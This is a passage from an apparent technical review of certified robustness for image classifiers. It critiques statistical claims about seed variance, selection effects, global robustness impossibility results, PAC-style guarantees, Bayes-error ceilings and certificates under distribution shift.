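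This criticism is fair for any paper that trains one network per method and credits the difference to the method. For the MNIST recipe at 0.007, the estimated range for the average certified share, based on ten networks, is about 34% to 75%, if the usual formula for a mean is roughly right with so few networks. Testing more images on the same ten networks would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from training.

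The 11 papers' own methods may not vary as much. Le and Cao describe ordinary training, while many of the papers use training designed to produce certificates. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) trained smoothed classifiers with five seeds for each of several methods. The standard deviation of the average certified radius was at most about 0.4% of its mean on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. This doesn't contradict Le and Cao, because an average over all radii is a steadier measure than the share at one radius, but it is a reason not to apply their 28.9 points to every method.

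Their statistical comparison for the frost networks is also fragile. They test whether the standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest improvement in the 11 papers, and get a p-value of 0.0456. But they use the standard deviation at radius 0.0009, which is 11.8 points and the largest of the six. Correcting for six choices raises the p-value to about 0.27.

Variation between training seeds does not affect a proof about a particular network at a given input, because the network's weights are fixed once training has finished. The confidence interval for that network's certified accuracy also stays valid if its premises hold. But retraining produces a new network, which the developer must certify again. Judging by the MNIST figures, the old certified accuracy would be almost no guide to the new one.

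Le and Cao anticipate the reply that a developer could pick the best seed, since verification concerns a specific model. They object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation, and that large gains from changing a seed give little reason to think the network has learned the structure of the task. The first objection applies to the reported score and no longer holds if the developer retests the chosen network on fresh data. The second may matter for how the network behaves elsewhere, but a certificate doesn't depend on why a network is robust.

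They also tested whether seeds that give high certified counts on some inputs do so on others, by splitting the 100 inputs into two halves and correlating the ten networks' certified counts across them. For MNIST the correlations were between 96.6% and 98.9%, depending on the radius. For the frost images they were between 31.1% and 83.4%. These figures come from the paper's results. Its discussion of related work instead gives 96.3% and 45.5%, and the second figure matches the result for the frost images at a radius of 0.0007.

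The correlations measure whether the ranking of the networks carries over to unseen data. Le and Cao interpret the low values as a failure of certified robustness itself to carry over, but a low correlation doesn't show that. If ten networks all have a certified accuracy near 62%, their order on 50 images is mostly luck and the correlation will be low, yet each network's score on the second half will still be close to 62%. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 31.1% is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −40% to 79%.

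### Choosing after looking at the results

Le and Cao use the first 100 test images, which prevents anyone from hand-picking images that favor a network. These images are a fair sample only if their position in the file is unrelated to their difficulty. In MNIST, the two are related. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, who published the data, warn that the first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000. Drawing 100 images at random avoids this problem and takes no extra effort.

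Some samples are unrepresentative by design. In the benchmark of 60 hard tasks that Ladner and colleagues describe, 30% of the tasks had timed out, compared with 4.99% of the 60,000 tasks they were drawn from. The benchmark's proposer drew a fixed number of tasks from each of four bands of running time, so someone who knew the size of each band could weight the results to estimate the result for all 60,000.

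Picking the best of several networks inflates its score. Suppose ten networks all have a certified accuracy of 60% in the population, and each is tested on its own 100 random images. The best score will average about 67.5%. With 10,000 images each, it will average about 60.8%. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports certified accuracies of 74% and 86.8% for two MNIST networks. In a check with ten seeds, each figure was the highest of the ten. The paper describes this as expected, because the researchers had tuned the training settings on the seed behind the reported results.

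The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the error level by the number of candidates, as *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) does for rules that let a model decline to answer. For ten networks, each interval then needs 99.5% confidence. If the selected network has 6,028 successes in 10,000, its interval widens only slightly, from 59.3–61.2% to 58.9–61.7%. But the developer has to count every candidate network, including those that never appear in a report.

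An assessor might also choose the radius after seeing which one gives a favourable figure. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which certifies how rarely compiler optimisation changes a network's decisions, warns that every step of its own searches over radii uses up permitted error, so the stated confidence doesn't cover the search as a whole.

The curve of certified accuracy against radius is the distribution of the inputs' largest proved radii, with misclassified inputs counted as failures at every radius. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality therefore gives a margin of √(ln 40/(2n)) around the whole curve at 95% confidence. This is the same as the earlier Hoeffding margin, 1.36 points for 10,000 inputs, but it holds at all radii at once, so the assessor can pick any radius after seeing the curve.

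Stopping early is a less obvious form of selection. If an assessor calculates an ordinary 95% interval at five equally spaced points during a long run, the chance that at least one of them misses the true value is about 14%. Stopping as soon as the lower limit passes a target makes the reported interval more likely to be one of those misses. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses intervals that stay valid however often the assessor checks them, but they require a somewhat larger sample.

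Public test sets combine several of these problems. Researchers have compared networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, and new methods build on earlier ones that scored well. If 1,000 networks had all been fixed before anyone saw the test images, a Hoeffding margin of 2.3 percentage points would cover all of them simultaneously. For a million networks the margin would be 3.0 points, so the number of networks alone has little effect on it.

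When researchers use earlier test results to design each new network, the correction must cover every network they might have built had those results been different. After 100 rounds in which they learned only whether the latest network beat the previous best, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, and the margin grows to 6.0 points. This is a worst case, and the actual bias may be much smaller. But reporting an interval of 59.3–61.2% for a network tuned on those images assumes there was no feedback from earlier results.

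An assessor can avoid the calculation, and the need to reconstruct how many networks the developer tried, by drawing a new random sample from the population after the developer has fixed the network and using it once. If 10,000 new images are too expensive to label and verify, 1,000 still give a margin of about three percentage points.

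## Claims about every input in a domain

The previous section put limits on the share of inputs on which a network is correct and robust. A claim of global robustness is stronger, since it means that no input will cause a failure. Verifiers usually work on one input at a time instead, because useful global properties are hard to find for complex networks (*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks*, 2021). An assessor might hope that enough local proofs will add up to a global one.

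### How much 10,000 proofs cover

An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, so the set of all possible images is a cube in 784 dimensions. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a smaller cube with sides of at most 0.2, and its volume is at most

$$0.2^{784}\approx 10^{-548}.$$

Even if none of them overlap, 10,000 such balls cover at most 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of the whole cube.

One objection is that volume is the wrong measure, because almost every point in the cube is an image of random static, which a digit reader will never receive. The relevant measure is the probability that a new input falls inside a certified ball, and this could be high if real digits lay very close together.

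Certified balls around the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are usually too small to contain a typical new image. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) measured the distance from each held-out image to the nearest training image. Rescaled to pixel values between 0 and 1, its averages correspond to a root-mean-square difference per pixel of about 0.13 for MNIST and 0.18 for CIFAR-10. The largest pixel difference between two images is at least their root-mean-square difference, so at these typical distances a new digit lies outside every ball of radius 0.1, and a new CIFAR-10 image is at least about 23 times as far from the nearest training image as a ball of radius 2/255 reaches.

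A few new inputs may be near-duplicates of certified ones, but most will fall outside every certified ball. An assessor can draw conclusions about new inputs only by treating the proofs as outcomes in a random sample, which supports a claim about a share of inputs but not about all of them.

### Why local robustness must fail somewhere

A classifier that isn't constant can't be locally robust at every point in a domain that contains the straight line between any two of its points, however small the robustness radius ε is. If the classifier gives different answers at two inputs, the line between them can be divided into steps no longer than ε. Were the classifier locally robust at every point on that line, no step could change the answer, so both inputs would get the same one.

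Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a classifier that predicts more than one class can't be locally robust at every input. The proof covers real-valued inputs, and also discrete ones if ε allows at least one step. Their example is a classifier with a single input, trained on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. Its prediction switches from 0 to 1 when the input reaches about 0.6946. The classifier is locally robust at all five training points for any ε below 0.0054, but at the switching point it isn't robust for any positive ε.

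The paper's proof is sound, but the paper goes too far in concluding that attempts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile" and that competition results showing networks to be robust must be wrong. A proof that the toy classifier is robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.005 remains true however the classifier behaves at 0.6946. The argument only rules out inferring that a classifier is robust, without qualification, from its robustness at particular inputs.

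Izza and Marques-Silva also rely on a definition from Cohen and colleagues, who call a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within some set around that input. Under this definition, the set can be smaller for inputs near the decision boundary, whereas the impossibility proof uses the same ε for every input.

The proof also needs a path between the two inputs that stays inside the domain. If the inputs that can occur form one cluster per class, with more than 2ε between clusters, a classifier can change its answer in the gaps and still be locally robust at every input that can occur. Izza and Marques-Silva mention constraints on the inputs as a topic for future work. They are more sceptical about describing the inputs with a probability distribution, because someone has to infer it from a tiny part of the input space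 and because an unlikely input is still possible. The second objection applies to claims about every input, but not to claims about how often failures occur.

### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

A classifier can avoid the impossibility result if it is allowed to refuse some inputs. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a reject answer, written ⊥, and call a classifier F globally robust if

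$$\text{for all } x_1,x_2 \text{ with } \|x_1-x_2\|\le\varepsilon:\quad F(x_1)=F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2)=\bot.$$

Two nearby inputs can then never get two different labels, although one of them may get a label and the other a rejection.

Their construction uses a limit Kᵢ on how fast the score yᵢ of label i can change anywhere in the input space. The network returns its top label j only if

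$$y_j>y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,r\quad\text{for every other label } i,$$

which guarantees that no perturbation up to size r can change the answer. Setting r = ε/2 makes the classifier globally robust for ε. If two accepted inputs are at most ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so all three points must have the same label.

In the one-input example with ε = 0.1, the classifier has to reject every input between about 0.645 and 0.745, including the training point at 0.7. Moving the switching point to 0.55 would let it accept all five training points for any ε below 0.3. Leino and colleagues encourage this during training by counting the rejection of any training input as an error.

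This guarantee covers every input without any sampling, but a classifier that rejects everything also satisfies it. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the network accepts an input and answers correctly. Leino and colleagues report that it does so on 63% of MNIST test inputs at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, an estimate with the usual sampling error.

The guarantee also depends on the limits Kᵢ. The method uses repeated approximation to estimate the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input, then multiplies these factors. If the approximation stops too early, a factor can come out too low and the guarantee may fail. The calculation must also allow for rounding errors, which Murray found could break certificates of this type.

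*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) uses the same approach to build networks that satisfy one of two weaker forms of robustness at every input they don't reject.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

As Leino and colleagues point out, their network behaves like an ordinary network combined with a routine that releases an answer only after certifying it. Any sound verifier could do the certifying if it were fast enough. α,β-CROWN, which was allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image in the runs described earlier, is far too slow for most uses. The limits Kᵢ are the same for all inputs, so a system can compute them in advance and check each new input with almost no extra computation.

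As Cullen and colleagues warned, an attacker may already have perturbed the input z that the system receives. If the attacker produced z by moving a clean input x by at most ε, and the system certifies z at radius ε, then x lies inside the certified ball. Therefore f(x) = f(z), meaning the system returned the answer it would have given without the attack.

This doesn't show that the network is robust around x for the same radius, because part of the ball around x may lie outside the ball around z. A certificate of radius r at z guarantees only a radius of r − ε at x.

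The certificate also can't show how far the attacker moved the input. In the one-input example, z = 0.75 gets the answer 1 and a certificate for ε = 0.05. If the attacker moved the input by no more than 0.05, the clean input was between 0.70 and 0.80 and also gets the answer 1. If the attacker moved the input from 0.66 to 0.75, the system issues the same certificate, even though the clean input gets the answer 0.

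The certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. For example, the model gives the answer 0 for an input of 0.6, with a certificate for ε = 0.05. The nearest training points are 0.4, labelled 0, and 0.7, labelled 1, so the training data do not determine the true label of 0.6.

Certifying at run time limits wrong answers across a population. Under any attack within ε, the system can release a wrong answer only if the network misclassifies the clean input. CNN-7 classified 83.54% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With run-time certification at 2/255, an attack within that radius could therefore produce wrong answers on at most 16.46% of the images.

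An attacker could still cause many rejections, and might target only images the network gets right, so that most of the answers it accepts are wrong. A global limit on the scores gives some protection, because an input that passes the check at 2ε will still pass at ε after any perturbation of size ε.

### Allowing a small share of exceptions

Another way around the impossibility result is to allow some inputs to fail. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, start from a property that covers only confident predictions: whenever the network's confidence in its answer is at least κ, no input within a radius ρ gets a different answer. They report that exact methods can verify such properties only for networks with up to a few hundred parameters. Their version instead requires

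$$P\big(\text{rob}(X)<\rho\ \big|\ \text{conf}(X)\ge\kappa\big)$$

to be small for a random input X. Here rob(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different answer, as measured by a chosen tool, which they call an oracle. The guarantee takes four steps:

1. Draw s random inputs and record two numbers for each, its robustness radius and the network's confidence. Each input becomes a point in a plane.
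2. For a given ρ and κ, find the region of the plane that holds the counterexamples, where the radius is below ρ and the confidence is at least κ.
3. Make s large enough for the sample to be an ε-net. This means that it contains at least one point from every such region with probability γ or more. (The ε in the name is this probability γ, not a radius.) If a region contains no sample points, its probability must be below γ.
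4. Divide by p_min, a lower limit on the share of inputs whose confidence is at least κ. Among those inputs, the share of counterexamples is below γ/p_min.

The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels, the number of classes or the size of the network. It depends on how complicated the regions are, which their VC dimension measures. This is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the regions pick out every possible subset of them, and here it is 2. The smallest sufficient s satisfies

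$$(2s)^2\,2^{-\gamma s/2}\le\frac{\delta}{2}\left(1-e^{-\gamma s/8}\right),$$

where δ is the permitted chance that the whole guarantee fails. For γ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, s is 989,534. With p_min = 0.01, an assessor can then say with 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs with confidence κ or more have a radius below ρ.

This holds simultaneously for every pair of ρ and κ that has no counterexample in the sample, up to a maximum κ beyond which there are too few confident inputs. If the assessor fixed a single pair in advance, about 53,000 inputs without a counterexample would be enough. Choosing ρ and κ after seeing the results therefore requires about 19 times as many samples.

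### How well the guarantee held on test images

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half of them with adversarial training, and ran the procedure 230 times. They then checked each guarantee on 10,000 test images that the procedure hadn't used.

| Oracle | Images sampled per run | Permitted share of exceptions | Runs consistent with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation (auto_LiRPA) | 31,635 | 5% | 78 of 80 |
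| Attack (PGD) | 989,534 | 1% | 133 of 150 |

The largest network had about 9.5 million parameters, and its slower runs took about five hours on average.

In total, 19 runs (8.3%) were inconsistent with the guarantee, although δ was 1%. Blohm and colleagues attribute many of these to unrepresentative samples in two groups of runs. Without those groups, 5 of 180 runs failed, which they consider close to 1%. But they chose the groups after seeing the results, so the lower rate is weak evidence. On the other hand, the check is noisy, because at the highest confidence levels it may use only about 100 test images, and two exceptions are then enough to exceed 1%.

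What the guarantee means depends on the oracle. Bound propagation gives proofs, but PGD is an attack that follows the network's gradients, so a result based on it bounds how often that attack would succeed, not how often an adversarial example exists.

The sampling is a bigger problem. The experiments used copies of held-out images with noise added to each pixel (standard deviation 8/256, or about 0.03). The theorem requires independent draws from the population, and noisy copies of the same image are not independent of each other.

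Blohm and colleagues prove a version for samples from the wrong distribution. If the probability of any event differs by at most Λ between the two distributions, the limit becomes

$$\frac{\gamma+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

With the PGD settings, Λ = 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to about 12%, and Λ = 0.01 leaves no guarantee. Noisy copies stay much closer to the old photographs than new photographs do, so the image distributions of noisy copies and new photographs barely overlap, and Λ is close to 1. The proof requires only that the distributions of radius and confidence be similar, which is much more plausible. The test-image results suggest that they often are, but nobody has bounded the difference.

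An assessor could avoid the problem by using the held-out images without noise. With 10,000 independent images and δ = 0.01, the formula gives γ of about 0.0072. If at least a quarter of inputs reach a given confidence level, fewer than 2.9% of the inputs that reach it would be exceptions.

Even with perfect sampling, a "probably approximately global" guarantee has significant gaps. A confident wrong answer counts as a success if it is stable. Inputs below the chosen confidence level have no guarantee. The bound on how often exceptions occur applies only to inputs drawn at random, so an attacker who can choose the starting input may be able to pick an exception.

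### Generated inputs and tolerated perturbations

A guarantee of this kind needs many fresh inputs, which a program can generate. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of handwriting that draws new characters in 50 classes. Its framework is PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, which requires the estimated failure rate to be within a chosen error of the true rate, with a chosen probability.

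They also replace local robustness with probabilistic robustness, which counts an input as robust if at most a share t of random perturbations within the radius change the answer. Very small shares are hard to measure by ordinary sampling, so for 60 characters they use a method that moves step by step towards the rare failures. They then fit a regression to those results to predict the shares for the other characters.

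| Tolerated share of perturbations, t | Characters counted as robust |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

About a fifth of the characters pass at 10⁻⁵ but fail at 10⁻¹⁵. They have adversarial examples that random perturbations would almost never hit. True local robustness requires t = 0, so at most 73.5% of the characters have it if these estimates are right. Blohm and colleagues' property is stricter in this respect, because it permits no exceptions within the radius if the oracle gives proofs. The PAC limit covers only random sampling error, not error in the regression.

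The result depends on the generator too. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) defines global robustness using a generative model for each class, which turns random numbers into images. With probability at least 1 − δ, every small change to those random numbers must give an image that the classifier labels correctly. Unlike the previous two properties, this one includes correctness, because the class is known in advance. But it limits the size of changes to the random numbers, not to the pixels.

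People misidentified or could not recognise 4 of 100 generated digits, so even a perfect classifier might not score 100%. One small classifier scored 99.79% on the ordinary test set, 98.89% on digits from one generator and 92.82% on digits from another generator trained on rotated and distorted examples. Two generators trained in the same way on separate data gave similar results. These figures measure only accuracy, because a full robustness check would have needed tens of thousands of verifier runs, each lasting up to a few minutes.

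### When the classes limit certified accuracy

No network's certified accuracy over a whole population can exceed 100% minus the Bayes error, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, given that some inputs could belong to more than one class.

Requiring robustness can lower the highest achievable accuracy further. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with class A below 0.5 and class B above. The Bayes error is zero. But for ε = 0.05, correctly classified robust inputs from different classes must be more than 0.1 apart, so any classifier that predicts both classes is wrong or not robust on at least 10% of inputs. A network with a certified accuracy of 90% would therefore be doing as well as the task allows.

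*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* estimates this ceiling from data. It blurs each class's distribution over the permitted perturbations and measures how much the classes then overlap. The estimated ceiling for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 is 67.49%. The best certified accuracy the paper cites, from 2023, is 62.84%. CNN-7 has since reached 66.04%, which would leave almost no room for improvement if the ceiling were exact.

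There are good reasons to doubt that it is exact. The paper estimates the Bayes error itself at only 3.1% to 5.2% for its two image collections, so most of the reduction comes from the blurring. The blurring step requires estimating how images are distributed in 3,072 dimensions from a few thousand examples per class.

The formula can also set the ceiling too low, because it scores classifiers on the blurred inputs. Suppose class A is spread evenly from 0 to 0.44 and class B from 0.56 to 1, with ε = 0.05. A classifier that switches at 0.5 is correct and robust at every input, but the formula gives a ceiling of about 99%.

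Measured distances between classes also suggest that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on CIFAR-10. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Balls of radius 2/255 around images from different classes are therefore far from overlapping, so some classifier is correct and robust at that radius on all the training images. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019), the lower bound on any classifier's error is likewise zero for CIFAR-10 up to a radius of about 0.2.

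These distances come from finite samples, and the smallest distance can only shrink as the sample grows. For MNIST, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports a smallest distance of 0.88 among 10,000 images, while *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports 0.737 for the training set. The smallest distance can be much lower for other tasks. Among 10,000 traffic signs it is 0.07, so balls around the closest pair start to overlap at a radius of 0.035, or about 9/255.

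*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* replies that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This is good evidence that some labels are uncertain, but it doesn't establish a 67.49% ceiling on certified accuracy. An assessor can't tell from a certified accuracy of 66% how much of the shortfall comes from the network, the verifier or the classes themselves.

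## When inputs in use differ from the test set

All the limits so far apply to inputs from the same population as the test set. In use, inputs may differ because a lens gets dirty or a customer installs the product in another country. Whether certified accuracy still supports a claim depends on how the inputs have changed.

### Three kinds of change

An assessor can pair each input x′ in use with a population input x that it could have come from. For example, x′ might be a photograph with sensor noise and x the same photograph without it. Let CA(ε) be certified accuracy in the population.

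If every x′ lies within ε of its x and has the same label, accuracy in use is at least CA(ε), as Mangal and colleagues prove. This holds whether the change from x to x′ is random or an attacker chooses it.

Now suppose the labels stay the same but inputs move by w on average, some more and some less. By Markov's inequality, at most a share w/ε of them move by more than ε, because otherwise those inputs alone would push the average above w. In the worst case, all of them were certified and now get wrong answers, so

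$$\text{accuracy in use}\;\ge\;\mathrm{CA}(\varepsilon)-\frac{w}{\varepsilon}.$$

If a share t of the inputs changes in any way, including their labels, accuracy falls by at most t. In the worst case, the network classified all of those inputs correctly before the change and misclassifies them all afterward.

The table applies these limits to CNN-7, which had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The calculation uses these test-set accuracies as population values. Allowing for sampling error would lower the limits by up to about 0.9 points.

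| Change | Limit on accuracy in use | CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Every input moves by at most 2/255 | CA(ε) | 66.04% |
| Inputs move by 0.2/255 on average | CA(ε) − w/ε | 56.04% |
| 5% change arbitrarily, the rest stay the same | ordinary accuracy − t | 78.54% |
| 5% change arbitrarily, the rest move by at most 2/255 | CA(ε) − t | 61.04% |

The limit for average movement falls quickly. If inputs move by 1/255 on average, which is half the certified radius, it guarantees only 16.04%.

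An assessor who knows certified accuracy at several radii can calculate a lower bound on accuracy in use from each and take the highest. Suppose a network has a certified accuracy of 70% at radius 1 and 50% at radius 4, and inputs move by 0.4 on average. By Markov's inequality, at most 40% of inputs move by more than 1 and at most 10% move by more than 4. Accuracy in use is therefore at least 30% based on the first radius and at least 40% based on the second.

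Together, the two figures guarantee at least 45% accuracy. The most damaging change would first move the 20% of inputs certified only for radius 1 just beyond that radius, which adds 0.2 to the average distance moved. The remaining 0.2 is enough to move another 5% of inputs just beyond radius 4, leaving 45% correct.

New scenes, sensors and classes usually count as arbitrary changes. A photograph of a new kind of scene will rarely lie within 2/255 of any image from the population. A new camera that adds 0.05 to every pixel value changes each image by more than six times the certified radius, so t is 100% and the guaranteed accuracy is zero. Accuracy might hardly change, but the certificates can't show that. The network gets every input from a new class wrong because it has no label for that class.

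Certificates don't help with arbitrary changes. The limit "ordinary accuracy minus t" is the same for a network without certificates, and the assessor still has to determine t. Certificates also don't measure how far an input has moved, so a claim that movements stay within ε has to be based on engineering knowledge, such as a sensor's noise specification.

### Certifying accuracy under a limited average shift

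Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, derive a limit on how far accuracy can fall when inputs shift by a bounded average distance, without needing a certificate for each input. Their system classifies one randomly transformed copy of an image instead of taking a vote over many copies.

They measure the shift by its Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that turns the population into the distribution in use. They set the distance between inputs with different labels to infinity, so a finite distance means that every input keeps its label. The proof has three steps:

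1. Take two inputs with the same label, a distance d apart. The distributions of their random copies overlap, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most ψ(d), a function that depends on the type of randomness.
2. A correct answer is one such event, so the chance of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(d).
3. The function ψ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as d grows. Its average over all pairs is therefore at most its value at the average distance w, and accuracy falls by at most ψ(w).

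For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the limit on the loss is

$$\psi(w)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right)-1.$$

With σ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the bound from Kumar and colleagues allows accuracy to fall by at most 8.0 points, while Markov's inequality with certificates of radius 0.5 allows a fall of 20 points. Kumar and colleagues also start from accuracy on single random copies instead of the share of certified inputs. Their "certified accuracy" is a lower limit on accuracy after the shift, and no individual input has a certificate.

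They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with three transformations that can move an image a long way in pixel terms:

- **Colour shift** multiplies the red, green and blue values by powers of two, then rescales the image. With Gaussian noise of σ = 10 in the exponents, doubling the red values in every image (w = 1) costs at most 4.0 points.
- **Brightness and saturation shift** changes the average of each. If the random shifts are spread evenly between 0 and a, the loss is at most w/a, or 8.3 points for w = 1 and a = 12.
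- **Hue shift** rotates all the hues in an image by the same angle. The random rotation covers the full circle, so an image and its hue-shifted version have identical distributions of random copies. The loss is zero for any shift, and the guaranteed accuracy is 87.9%.

A similar method works for colour shifts. If the system keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it, the original scaling no longer matters, and the guaranteed accuracy is 87.1% however large the shift is. Both guarantees are strong because the classifier no longer uses the information that the shift changes.

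These guarantees cover only shifts of exactly the stated kind. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between two images to infinity if no hue rotation turns one into the other. If even 1% of the images in use have no counterpart in the population, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the theorem doesn't limit how far accuracy can fall. An assessor can treat those images as arbitrarily changed and subtract their share, t, from 87.9%. But moving from daylight to street lighting doesn't rotate every hue by the same angle, so t could be close to 100%. Kumar and colleagues leave harder shifts, such as weather patterns, to future work.

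The stated 99.9% confidence also covers only the random transformations, not how well the test images represent the population. This is because each certificate uses 100,000 samples, but CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so some samples must share an image.

### What later limits assume

More recent work extends these limits but relies on assumptions that are hard to meet. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) state that the average loss in use is at most the average loss in the population plus wL, where w is the Wasserstein distance and L is a Lipschitz constant for the network's loss. They assume that each input has the same label probabilities before and after the shift, but their proof also requires the label to stay the same as an input moves.

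The result can fail if the distance between inputs ignores changes in the true answer. Suppose every input is either 0.49, with the true answer 0, or 0.51, with the true answer 1, and the network always returns 0. If 99% of the population is at 0.49 but 99% of the inputs in use are at 0.51, the error rate rises from 1% to 99%. The limit on the error rate stays at 1%, because the average movement is less than 0.02 and L is zero when the output never changes. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the distance between inputs with different true answers to infinity.

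Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train networks against both distribution shift and sampling error. Their guarantee requires more training examples than the number of small balls needed to cover the space of possible inputs, unless the allowance for sampling error is very large. They argue that this requirement is less demanding than it sounds because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 independent ways.

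Covering a 26-dimensional ball of diameter 1 takes at least 5²⁶ (about 10¹⁸) balls of radius 0.1, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee at this scale, although the training method may still work well in practice.

Other papers limit different quantities. In conformal prediction, a model returns a set of answers that should contain the right one with a stated probability. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) and *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026) use Wasserstein distances to limit how far that probability can drift. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) does the same for audits of fairness between groups.

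The approach in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) may suit an assessor better because it checks part of the premise against data instead of assuming it. Its algorithm tests whether certain averages of the new inputs, called moments, match those of the old distribution.

### Certificates as a warning of errors

A system can also try to certify each input as it arrives. In *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested whether a missing certificate is a useful sign of an error. They trained four small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs and ran GPUPoly, a verifier based on bound propagation.

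The certificates helped on ordinary test images. In one typical case, the network classified about 90% of images correctly and about 8% wrongly before certification. Accepting only certified answers left about 80% correct and 2% wrong. This raised accuracy among accepted answers from about 92% to 98%, but it also rejected about one in nine correct answers. An assessor should compare this with a simpler filter, such as rejecting answers with low confidence scores, which might do as well.

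Franco and colleagues then altered the test images and measured, for each alteration, how well certified radii separate right answers from wrong ones. Their score, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a larger certified radius than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for two convolutional networks, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training.

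| Alteration | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: AUC | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 85.7% | 90.8% | 87.7% |
| Blur | 91.7% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Rotation by up to 30° | 63.8% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 77.2% |
| Scaling by a factor of 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% | 38.6% | 54.4% |

The certificates become less informative as the networks make more errors. On the rescaled images, both networks are wrong more than 60% of the time, and a large certified radius is little evidence that an answer is correct. A filter that works well on the test set could therefore fail where it is most needed, on inputs that the networks often get wrong.

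Franco and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network was generally easier to certify than the ordinary one, but it didn't consistently keep more of its accuracy when the inputs changed. It lost less accuracy than the ordinary network under rotation but more under blur (5.1 points, compared with 1.0).

This evidence concerns certificates on altered images and comes from small networks and one type of image. It doesn't show whether certified accuracy on a test set predicts failures in use. Researchers would need to compare many networks' certified accuracies with their failure counts in the same application to find out.

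### Irrelevant inputs can have large certificates

A traffic-sign classifier labels even a photograph of a frog as a traffic sign, and a verifier may well certify that label as robust. Franco and colleagues prove that this is to be expected for ReLU networks when inputs are far from the training data.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. Multiplying an input x by a growing factor α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. There, the margin grows in proportion to α, but a perturbation of a given size can change it by at most a fixed amount, so the certified radius grows without limit.

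The toy classifier from the first section, with margin 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, shows the effect. At (0.5, 0.4), its answer can first change at ε = 0.24. At (50, 40), a hundred times further from the origin, the margin is 70.5 and the answer can first change at ε = 14.1.

The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two labels have scores with the same slopes and the whole ball around the input fits inside the region. Franco and colleagues accept that it rarely applies directly to images, because pixel values can't go above 1. It is more relevant to inputs with no fixed range. If a sensor switches from metres to millimetres, its readings become 1,000 times larger, and the network may return a meaningless answer with a very large certificate.

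Their experiments show that irrelevant images can get certificates even when their pixel values are in the normal range. They trained networks on all 43 classes of traffic signs, then ran the verifier on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs. For a network with 83.3% accuracy, a random CIFAR-10 photograph had a larger certified radius than a random traffic sign about 81% of the time. At a radius where the verifier certified 95% of the signs, it certified 99.3% of the photographs.

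This was the worst case, from a network whose training included irrelevant images so that it would respond to them differently. On the same network, standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs reached AUCs above 97%. For three networks trained in other ways, certified radii separated signs from irrelevant images with AUCs of 55–72%, while the best standard detector reached 67–89%.

A system that certifies each input at run time therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, which Franco and colleagues also recommend.

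### Weighting failures by how often each kind of input occurs

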